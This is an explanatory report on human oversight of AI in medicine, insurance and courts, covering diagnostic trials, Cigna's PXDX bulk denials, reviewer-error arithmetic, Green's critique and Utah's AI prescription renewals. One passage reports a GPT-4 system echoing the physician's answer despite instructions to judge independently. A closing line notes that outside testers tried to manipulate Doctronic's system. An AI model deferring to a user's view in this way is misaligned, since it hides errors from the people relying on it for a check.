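| Study | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, customized GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Chanda and colleagues, CORA | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |

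Goh and colleagues, whose trial Sánchez describes, randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through difficult cases. Graders scored their reasoning as well as their final diagnosis. Access made no significant difference, even though GPT-4 alone did much better than the physicians. The physicians may not have known how to question the model, or they may have dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial tested neither explanation. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the same group's later trial on managing patients' care found that physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

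In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to improve how physicians and AI work together. Seventy physicians worked with a version of GPT-4 that gave its own diagnosis, compared it with the physician's, and commented on where the two agreed and disagreed. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent, and those who had to commit to an answer first scored 82 percent, compared with 75 percent for physicians without AI. After a second opinion from the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

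The AI alone scored highest here too, but the paper reports its score as both 87 and 90 percent, and the difference from the assisted physicians was not statistically significant. The comparison included only 30 of the AI's answers. In the transcripts, the AI also seemed to be influenced by the physician's answer when it saw that answer first, although it was instructed to analyze the case independently. An AI influenced in this way is less likely to catch the physician's mistakes, and the physician may wrongly take its agreement as confirmation.

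None of these trials included deliberate errors in the AI's advice, so they mostly show what happens when a model is good. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that did. According to Sánchez, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose when to consult the model. Those whose AI advice contained serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received normal advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course reduced the harm, only that it did not eliminate it.

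A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also planted errors in three of six cases, this time in advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the 72 physicians saw the advice alone. The other half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each piece of advice, a rating and a colored traffic light based on the judgment of three different language models. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

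Doctors can therefore catch more errors if a warning shows them where to look. But other models did part of the checking in this trial, and such warnings will fail when all the models make the same mistake. The errors were also far more frequent than a hospital would tolerate.

The problem may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert.

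### Real patients in Kenya

Written cases leave out much of medical work, such as deciding what to ask a patient and dealing with a full waiting room. Some of the best evidence from real clinics comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. AI Consult, a language model, checks the notes Penda's clinicians enter and warns them about possible mistakes.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the AI Consult software made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to physicians who reviewed the records. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues then examined what happened when the software was wrong. Their panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and judged that the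 AI had made a harmful recommendation in 115. In 67 of these, the recommendation appeared in the clinician's final notes. In 118 other records, a risk in the clinician's original notes was completely gone from the final version.

The clinicians failed to stop more than half of the harmful recommendations, but they used the AI to fix a larger number of their own mistakes. The counts alone do not show which mattered more, because one dangerous prescription can outweigh several minor improvements.

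A later randomized trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. It assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favored the AI, but the difference was still not significant. However, experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as better.

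Since treatment rarely failed in either group, the AI had little room to reduce failures. The clinicians also ignored much of its advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had issued its most serious type of warning, and rated 918 of its responses as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and rejected it in 232. The experts considered 716 of these choices unjustified.

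Another trial from routine care found no sign of blind copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that specialists whose patients had first talked to a chatbot wrote notes that a classifier could hardly distinguish from those of other specialists. The specialists whose patients used the chatbot may have formed their own judgment, or the chatbot may have had little to add.

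### Cigna's bulk denials

Coverage review has no equivalent of MASAI or of the trials with planted errors, so the best evidence on how reviewers behave comes from journalists. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, another news organization, described a system that the American insurer Cigna called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness. When a claim did not match, the system sent it to a Cigna doctor for denial. The program was simple and barely an AI by today's standards, but the doctor's role was the same as with more advanced software.

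According to the company's documents, Cigna's doctors used PXDX to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials electronically in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on the 300,000 denials, or 1.2 seconds on each. At five minutes per claim, they would have spent 25,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, including a claim for a $350 blood test from Nick van Terheyden, a physician. The test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying that his records did not show an earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test.

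Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had designed the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the figures. It also pointed out that these reviews took place after treatment, so they determined who paid and did not prevent anyone from getting care. ProPublica reported that when members of Congress later asked about PXDX, the company said it welcomed the chance to explain the process to regulators and correct what it considered mischaracterizations.

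The journalists' evidence about costs suggests that Cigna did not review these denials carefully. Former executives said that it could cost a few hundred dollars to process a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor looking at the claim. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list and expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year, which would save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. If these figures are right, reviewing each claim in the usual way would have cost more than the denials saved.

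None of this shows how many of the denials were wrong, and appeals would not have revealed it either, because Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. A former executive who helped design the system said that it targeted claims the company had a right to deny, and he may have been right about most of them. But a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim has almost no chance of noticing the exceptions, so in practice the denials were automated, even though the letters carried a physician's name.

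### What a signature proves

Every one of these denials carried a doctor's signature. To see why this is weak evidence of review, suppose that a regulator wants to know whether a doctor read the file before she signed a denial. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief,

odds that she read it, given the signature = odds beforehand × (chance of signing if she read it ÷ chance of signing if she did not)

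A doctor who never opens files signs every denial that the software proposes. A doctor who reads them refuses when she finds a mistake, perhaps in one case in ten, so she is 0.9 times as likely to sign a given denial. A signature on a denial is therefore slight evidence that the doctor did not read the file. If the regulator at first saw a 50 percent chance that the doctor had read it, the signature should lower that estimate to about 47 percent.

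The time spent is more informative, but only when it is very short. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, but a file may stay open for ten minutes because the doctor is reading it carefully or because they have stepped away.

The same applies to a radiologist's signature on a report. We can trust the radiologists in MASAI because researchers followed the women for two years and counted the cancers that screening had missed. Nobody has published a comparable count for PXDX.

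### Why the results differ

Sánchez suggests that people benefit most from AI when they can easily check its output. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a mammogram, and a doctor performing a colonoscopy can move the camera closer, but checking a diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making it. As Sánchez says, this is still a hypothesis, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify. The radiologists in Dratsch's study may have been so easily misled because they saw only a rating for the whole image, with no particular spot to check.

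How much a doctor gains from using a machine also depends on the difference in their skill. When they are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, she can gain a lot by combining its answer with her own. When the machine is much better, she will probably do worse than it unless she rarely overrules it. This may explain why doctors using a language model are so often more accurate than doctors alone but less accurate than the model alone.

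Insurance reviewers also have less time and less incentive to catch mistakes than radiologists in a screening program. Cigna, for example, sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared.

Finally, even a careful clinician with enough time could not catch some mistakes by looking at one patient at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independently tested it. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who investigated every alert could have dismissed the false alarms, but this would not have revealed the missed cases, because they triggered no alert.

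## What makes human oversight meaningful?

Human oversight is meaningful when the overseer has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a more exact definition. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

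- She has causal power, meaning that she can really change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives her none, and neither does a right to object that everyone ignores.
- She has epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough to recognize a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
- She has self-control, so that she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone who has barely slept may lack it, and so may someone whose job is so dull that nobody could concentrate on it.
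- She has fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions software could have the other three and use them to do harm.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the setting.

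The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate. This shifts attention from the reviewer's state of mind to how her employer treats her, because a reviewer who fears punishment for overriding the system has little agency, however alert she is.

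Poland's job centers show the difference between formal and real authority. Between 2014 and 2019 they used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisors could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

### What to check in a courtroom and on a ward

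An inspector can ask who may override a decision, what information they see, how long they have, and what happens to them afterwards. These questions help because she cannot directly observe whether overseers understand enough to judge the decision or have good intentions.

| Condition | In a courtroom | On a hospital ward |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: who may override? | The judge can depart from the score without anyone's approval, and her decision takes effect at that hearing | The doctor on duty can change a patient's priority herself, including at night |
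| Epistemic access: what do they see? | The case file, the facts the tool leaves out, and its error rate for similar defendants | The scan or chart itself, and the kinds of cases the software tends to miss |
| Self-control: how long do they have? | Minutes per hearing, and hearings since the last break | Minutes per patient, hours into the shift, and interruptions |
| Fitting intentions: what happens if they override? | Whether overrides affect assignments, discipline or re-election | Whether pay, targets or performance reviews reward agreement with the software |

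Most of these questions will have favorable answers in the written policies, so it would be better to check what happened in the last twenty overrides. If the doctor had to phone a manager each time, or if there were no overrides, the policy probably does not describe how the ward works.

Overseers' intentions are the hardest to check, and employers influence them more than they may admit. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research service with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016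 to 2019, had staff to check the notices. Many of them, working under targets that rewarded volume, passed the notices on without proper review.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about the design of oversight jobs, suggests that more satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have good intentions. More satisfying work may help with boredom, but it seems unlikely to help much when an insurer pays its reviewers to agree with the automated decision.

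### When review makes things worse

A reviewer can appear to meet all four conditions and still add more mistakes than she removes. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 percent of the errors but also reverses 5 percent of the 900 correct decisions. She leaves 60 of the tool's errors and adds 45 of her own, so the total rises from 100 to 105.

As before, e is the tool's error rate, c the share of its errors that she corrects, and s the share of correct outputs that she reverses, and review helps only if

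e × c > (1 − e) × s

Here the left side is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so review fails by a small margin. To pass, a reviewer who catches 40 percent of this tool's errors must wrongly reverse fewer than 4.4 percent of its correct outputs.

There is a simpler way to put the rule. In a two-way decision, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. This reviewer made 85 overrides and 40 of them were right, or 47 percent. To find out whether review beats the tool alone, then, a hospital only has to check the cases in which its doctors disagreed with the tool. (With more than two options, a doctor can replace one wrong diagnosis with another, which changes nothing in the count.)

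Counting errors equally is often a mistake, though. Suppose all 1,000 outputs are denials of care, as they would be under laws that send only denials to a physician. The reviewer gets 40 patients the care they need and approves 45 unnecessary treatments. She does more good than harm if a wrong denial is more than 45 ÷ 40 = 1.125 times as bad as a wrong approval, and most people would say the ratio is much higher.

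Now suppose that all 1,000 outputs recommend releasing a defendant, and that 100 of these defendants would miss court. A judge with exactly the same skill jails 40 people who would have missed court and 45 who would have turned up. Her review is worthwhile only if a missed hearing is more than 1.125 times as bad as jailing someone needlessly, which is hard to believe when the person in jail may lose his job. The general rule is

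e × c × (harm of each error she corrects) > (1 − e) × s × (harm of each error she introduces)

If a tool can recommend either detention or release, the court needs to count overrides of each recommendation separately. It might find that its judges do well when they overrule recommendations to detain but badly when they overrule recommendations to release. It could then make release recommendations harder to overrule without changing the rules for detention recommendations.

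### How people and AI perform together

Real reviewers vary widely in whether they pass this test. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a correction for small samples.

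| How people with AI compared with... | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
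| The better of the two, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in tasks that involve choosing between fixed options, as bail and diagnosis mostly do. In over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision, as a human oversight law would require.

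One set of experiments in the analysis shows the pattern clearly because the researchers used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with AI 69 percent. When they had to identify birds, the AI alone again scored 73 percent, but people alone scored 81 percent and people with AI 90 percent. Adding people to the AI therefore reduced accuracy in the first task and increased it in the second. Vaccaro and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

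The averages combine experiments with very different results, and the participants ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers. A particular hospital can't use these averages to determine whether its radiologists improve on its software. If the law rules out full automation, the relevant comparison for a hospital is between doctors with AI and doctors without it, and doctors usually do better with AI. The comparison with AI alone shows how much accuracy is lost because of the legal requirement.

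Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 420 mostly newer papers and found much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, since few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

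Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test, because those experiments may also have differed in other ways. If the idea is correct, a hospital might do better to have software measure a tumor and the doctor choose the treatment than to have both choose a treatment and the doctor decide when they disagree.

### Explanations

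The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers do better when they see the reasons for a score, although seeing them ought to improve epistemic access. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations. The 2026 one found that people gained more from AI that provided explanations, but this does not show that the explanations caused the larger gain.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis that may explain the difference. Explanations reduced overreliance when checking them was easier than doing the task unaided and when people had a reason to check them. A box drawn around a suspicious spot on a scan meets the first condition, but a list of forty weighted factors behind a risk score probably does not. Where reviewers have no independent sense of the right answer, as with credit scores, the EDPS sees clear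 advantages in systems simple enough to understand directly, such as short lists of rules.

### Deciding before seeing the score

A judge who first learns that the software rates a defendant as high risk will tend to notice facts that fit the rating, an effect psychologists call anchoring. One remedy is to have her record a provisional decision before she sees the score. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case before they decided partly countered anchoring, though it also made them like the system less.

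Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice can make decisions worse when the advice is good. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's opinion first. The trial included no planted errors, so it was better suited to detecting this drawback than the benefit of independent judgment. Requiring people to answer first makes the most sense where the tool is often wrong or its errors do serious harm, and the least sense in an emergency.

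Another, perhaps larger, advantage of recording each doctor's first decision is that the hospital can then count how often doctors abandon a correct diagnosis after seeing the software's answer.

### Planted errors

Airport security tests screeners' attention with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed each one. Hospitals and insurers could adapt this method, which the EDPS recommends for keeping reviewers alert when real errors are rare. The EDPS also cites research in which people who encountered system failures during training relied less on automation afterwards.

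Planting errors gives a direct estimate of c, the share of errors caught. If an insurer plants 50 wrong denials and a physician stops 20, her rate is 40 percent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The insurer should also plant correct denials, or a physician could get a perfect score by rejecting every denial.

A fake result must never affect a real patient's treatment. Nobody can plant a fictional defendant in a live bail hearing, so courts would have to use old case files in training sessions, where judges know they are being tested. The planted errors also have to resemble the tool's real ones. A physician who notices that a male patient was denied a pregnancy scan may still miss a discharge date that is four days too early.

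Tests of reviewers should continue after the first month, because a first-day test comes before they have had time to develop a habit of relying on the system. In Spatola's research, people relied more over time on systems that simply gave them answers, and later missed even obvious errors.

### Time limits and written reasons

Reviewers' caseloads must be limited because oversight requires self-control and knowledge. Sterz and colleagues point out that extreme time pressure can remove even a reviewer's causal power, if the chance to override a decision passes before they can act. The EDPS cites aviation research in which time pressure made people more likely to accept a computer's answer without looking for contrary evidence.

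None of this research establishes a daily limit on cases, but a regulator could work one out by timing careful reviewers. If reading a nursing home file properly takes 12 minutes, a physician with six hours for reviews can handle 30 files, and an insurer that assigns her 200 makes it impossible for her to read most of them properly. Difficult files take longer, so the limit should apply to the average and leave her free to spend an hour on one patient.

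Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions in writing may make them more careful. But many organizations ask for reasons only when a reviewer overrides the system, and Sterz and colleagues argue that this can discourage overrides that should be made. They do not test the claim, but it is plausible, especially for a tired reviewer who can accept the system's output with one click but must write a report to override it.

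A fairer rule would require reviewers to explain their decision in a sentence or two whether they accept or reject the system's recommendation, at least in a random sample of cases. The explanation should mention a fact about the particular patient or defendant, because a reviewer can write "I agree with the assessment" without opening the file.

### A second reader

The EU's AI Act already requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on certain biometric identifications. The EDPS suggests wider use of this "four-eyes principle". The second person can check the first one's decision, or both can decide without seeing each other's answer, so the first opinion can't influence the second.

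Much depends on what happens when they disagree. Take the 1,000 denials again, and add a second reviewer with the same skill whose mistakes are independent of the first one's:

| Who can overturn a denial | Wrong denials corrected | Correct denials overturned | Errors left in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| Either of two reviewers | 64 | 88 | 124 |
| Two reviewers, only if they agree | 16 | 2 | 86 |

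Requiring two reviewers to agree on an override makes a harmful review useful, because two people seldom make the same wrong override by chance. But it also leaves out 24 patients whom a single reviewer would have helped. If a wrong denial is three times as bad as a wrong approval, letting either reviewer overturn a denial is the best of the three arrangements, and requiring agreement is the worst.

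These figures assume more independence than is realistic. Two doctors with the same training will often find the same case confusing, and if they always agreed, the second would add a salary but catch none of the first's mistakes.

### Auditing overrides

Auditors can most easily measure how often reviewers disagree with the system. According to the EDPS, an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 percent of cases. This rate is a good reason to look more closely, but it does not show that the officers were careless, since the system may usually have been right.

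A high override rate is even weaker evidence of meaningful oversight. The reviewer in the worked example overrode the tool in 85 of 1,000 cases, or 8.5 percent, which is within the 8 to 15 percent that Northpointe told agencies to expect. Depending on which 85 cases she picked, the final number of errors could be from 15 to 185. If she picked them at random, it would be about 168. An agency that set a minimum override rate would therefore risk increasing errors.

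*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining rejection rates together with the reasons given, the time spent and a close reading of individual cases. This seems right, provided someone also checks whether a sample of the overrides was correct. In medicine, a panel of specialists can often check this later. In bail cases, it is possible only for overrides that led to release, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

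Audits that sample past cases can also miss errors that affect a small group. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and giving patients and defendants an easy way to report mistakes.

### Proving compliance

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two kinds of evidence of good oversight that a regulator could demand. An auditor can work through a checklist, with items such as whether the reviewer has had training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can have reviewers oversee the system for a set period and measure whether they notice its errors and override them correctly.

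Checklists require few resources, but a hospital can pass one even if its reviewers catch no errors. Experiments can measure whether reviewers catch errors, but they require expertise, their results may not apply to other hospitals, and they go out of date when the software or staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and an experiment if the results are unclear. They also warn that, without concrete standards, an organization could justify almost any arrangement after the fact.

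The number of cases needed to test a reviewer is an obstacle. A hospital would need roughly 13,000 cases with known answers to show, by the usual statistical standard, that the reviewer in the worked example does slightly more harm than good. It could detect a reviewer who overrode the system at random within a hundred or so cases. Testing can therefore identify very bad review with a practical number of cases, and a regulator should probably not expect a small hospital to prove more than that.

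The AI Act makes the task harder by setting the wrong requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that developers must help reviewers remain aware of automation bias, which is different from preventing it. The hospital or court, not the developer, controls some of the causes, such as workload and office culture. Proving that a reviewer relied too much on the software also requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

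Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals that reviewers could be required to meet, in order of increasing difficulty: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and doing better together with the system than either could alone. Based on the meta-analyses, a regulator that required the third would shut down most existing arrangements. Baum and Laux add that it is hard to set any threshold without an agreed measure of "safe enough".

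Bauer expects that until the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, contracts will determine whether human review is real, if anything does. A hospital could, for example, refuse to buy software unless the developer provides test cases with known errors and lets the hospital publish how its doctors performed on them.

### Green's objection

Green argues that a human oversight rule can do harm even when the reviewers change nothing. When politicians and the public worry that a tool is inaccurate or unfair, the government promises that a person will check its results. People then stop worrying, and the government adopts the tool. But if the person cannot reliably detect the tool's mistakes, the promise has only made a bad tool acceptable.

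Of the 41 policies Green surveyed, 20 restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a nominal reviewer. Others require the reviewer to have discretion or to be meaningfully involved. Green doubts that these policies work much better, because people who are free to override algorithms usually do it poorly. If officials trust a tool so little that they want frequent overrides, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

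Green's best example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in Eric Loomis's case. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use scores if they may only accompany sentences that judges would have chosen anyway. Scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and then their accuracy matters.

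Agencies can also promote an algorithm as objective, then play down its role by pointing to the human reviewer. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for its precision and objectivity, but called it a mere second opinion when critics objected. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare such reassurances to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They advise anyone told that a system has a human in the loop to ask what effect the human has and whether there is evidence of it.

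Wilson and colleagues go too far when they infer from the 2024 meta-analysis that better models may produce worse outcomes. The losses in the meta-analysis were relative to the AI working alone. People who used AI to spot fake hotel reviews did worse than the AI, but much better than people working without AI.

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions. The agency would have to explain why the algorithm is suitable, and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not proceed without approval. Adding a human reviewer would not make up for missing evidence. The EDPS also wants institutional review and public evaluation alongside human oversight, and would prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights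 instead of relying on reviewers to correct them.

This rule is better than one that assumes oversight works. It does not depend on Green's pessimism about reviewers, since an agency whose staff are as good at their task as the bird-watchers were at theirs could show it and proceed. But the rule would be difficult to apply. A rural county cannot run its own randomized trial of bail decisions, and results from a large city may not apply there. Green also wrote about government agencies, whereas a private health insurer does not answer to voters, so a regulator would have to examine the insurer's evidence and decide whether to approve.

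### What imperfect review still provides

A defender of human oversight can accept the arithmetic and still reject Green's conclusion. Even if the reviewer adds five errors per thousand, a patient can ask for the reviewer's reasons, an appeal body can examine them, and somebody is responsible for the decision. A society might reasonably accept a few more mistakes to have that accountability.

Sterz and colleagues' account of responsibility gives this reply some support. On that account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for her decisions, even if they are no better on average than the software's. Judges, for example, were responsible for their sentences before anyone could compare those sentences with an algorithm's.

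A physician who signs fifty denials in ten seconds is responsible for signing without reading, but she knows too little about the patients to answer for what happened to them. If one of them appeals, she cannot explain the denial. Her involvement costs money and reassures the public, but the patients are no better off than they would be with the software alone.

Like Elish, Green worries that even good reviewers would take the blame for choices made by agency leaders and developers. Sterz and colleagues accept that several people can be responsible for the same risk, so a law could also hold managers liable. But most oversight rules focus much more on the reviewer than on managers, so Green's worry is justified until that changes.

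A right of appeal does not require a person to make the first decision, so the first reviewer mainly contributes a written explanation that the appeal body can check against the file. A government that defends human review on this basis, rather than for its accuracy, should require reasons specific to each case and make sure someone reads them.

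## Can any high-risk decision safely be left to a machine?

American regulators have already let machines make some medical decisions without a person reviewing each one. At least one of these machines, which screens for eye disease, probably helps people who would otherwise go unexamined. A law requiring human review of every high-risk decision would forbid its use. Utah's newer experiment with drug prescriptions is harder to judge.

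### An eye exam without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but early treatment often prevents it. In April 2018 the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first device to screen for the disease without a clinician interpreting the retinal images.

An assistant in a primary care office photographs the patient's eyes. If the pictures are good enough, the software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that she does not and should come back in 12 months.

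Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, tested the device with colleagues at ten primary care sites and published the results in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The camera operators were ordinary clinic staff with a few hours of training. An independent reading center graded more detailed photographs of the same eyes without seeing the software's results. Among the 819 participants with complete results, the software flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease (87 percent) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (90 percent). The researchers had set minimums of 85 and 82.5 percent in advance.

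Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 diabetic patients have the disease. At these rates, the device finds 87 of them, misses 13, and refers about 94 patients who don't have it to a specialist. The specialist will correct the false alarms, but nobody reviews the 13 missed cases until the next exam. That delay is tolerable mainly because the disease usually develops slowly.

The 13 missed patients also have to be compared with the patients nobody examines. In a 2024 trial with 164 diabetic patients aged 8 to 21, Risa Wolf and colleagues gave half the patients an AI eye exam during a clinic visit and referred the other half to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group completed the exam, but only 22 percent of the second group saw an eye doctor within six months. Of the patients the software flagged, 64 percent then saw an eye doctor.

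If the clinic's patients behaved the same way, referral alone would find about 22 of the 100 cases, even if the specialists never made a mistake. The device would get 64 percent of 87, or about 56, to a specialist. Its advantage comes from examining people during a visit they were making anyway. The trial did not measure whether the device saved anyone's sight.

The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said it accepts liability for the device's diagnoses when clinics use it as instructed. This seems fair, because a primary care doctor usually cannot check the software's reading. The clinic would still be responsible for failing to pass on a result.

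### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot goes further, because the software's decision can give a patient access to a drug. Doctronic, a health technology startup, runs an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system launched with about 190 drugs and a fee of $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

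The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties had signed by late October 2025 despite its title, sets out the procedure:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks the prescription against a database of pharmacy records.
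3. It asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in her health.
4. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. The patient and the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

State and federal law do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own rules and the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The developer of the eye device had to present a trial before selling it, but Utah is gathering much of its evidence while patients use the AI program.

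Doctors' involvement is meant to shrink in stages. Under the original agreement, a doctor would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it did. Doctors would then review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The state has since tightened the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs must now reach 250 filled prescriptions separately, and the office must approve the move to the next stage. Under the original rule, 250 renewals of mostly blood pressure pills might have ended prior review for blood thinners too.

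Even so, 250 renewals is a small sample for detecting rare harm. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so 250 renewals without a serious error would rule out only rates above about 1.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. There could still be more than 100 serious errors in a drug group with 10,000 renewals.

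### What the first months showed

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system had found possible vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

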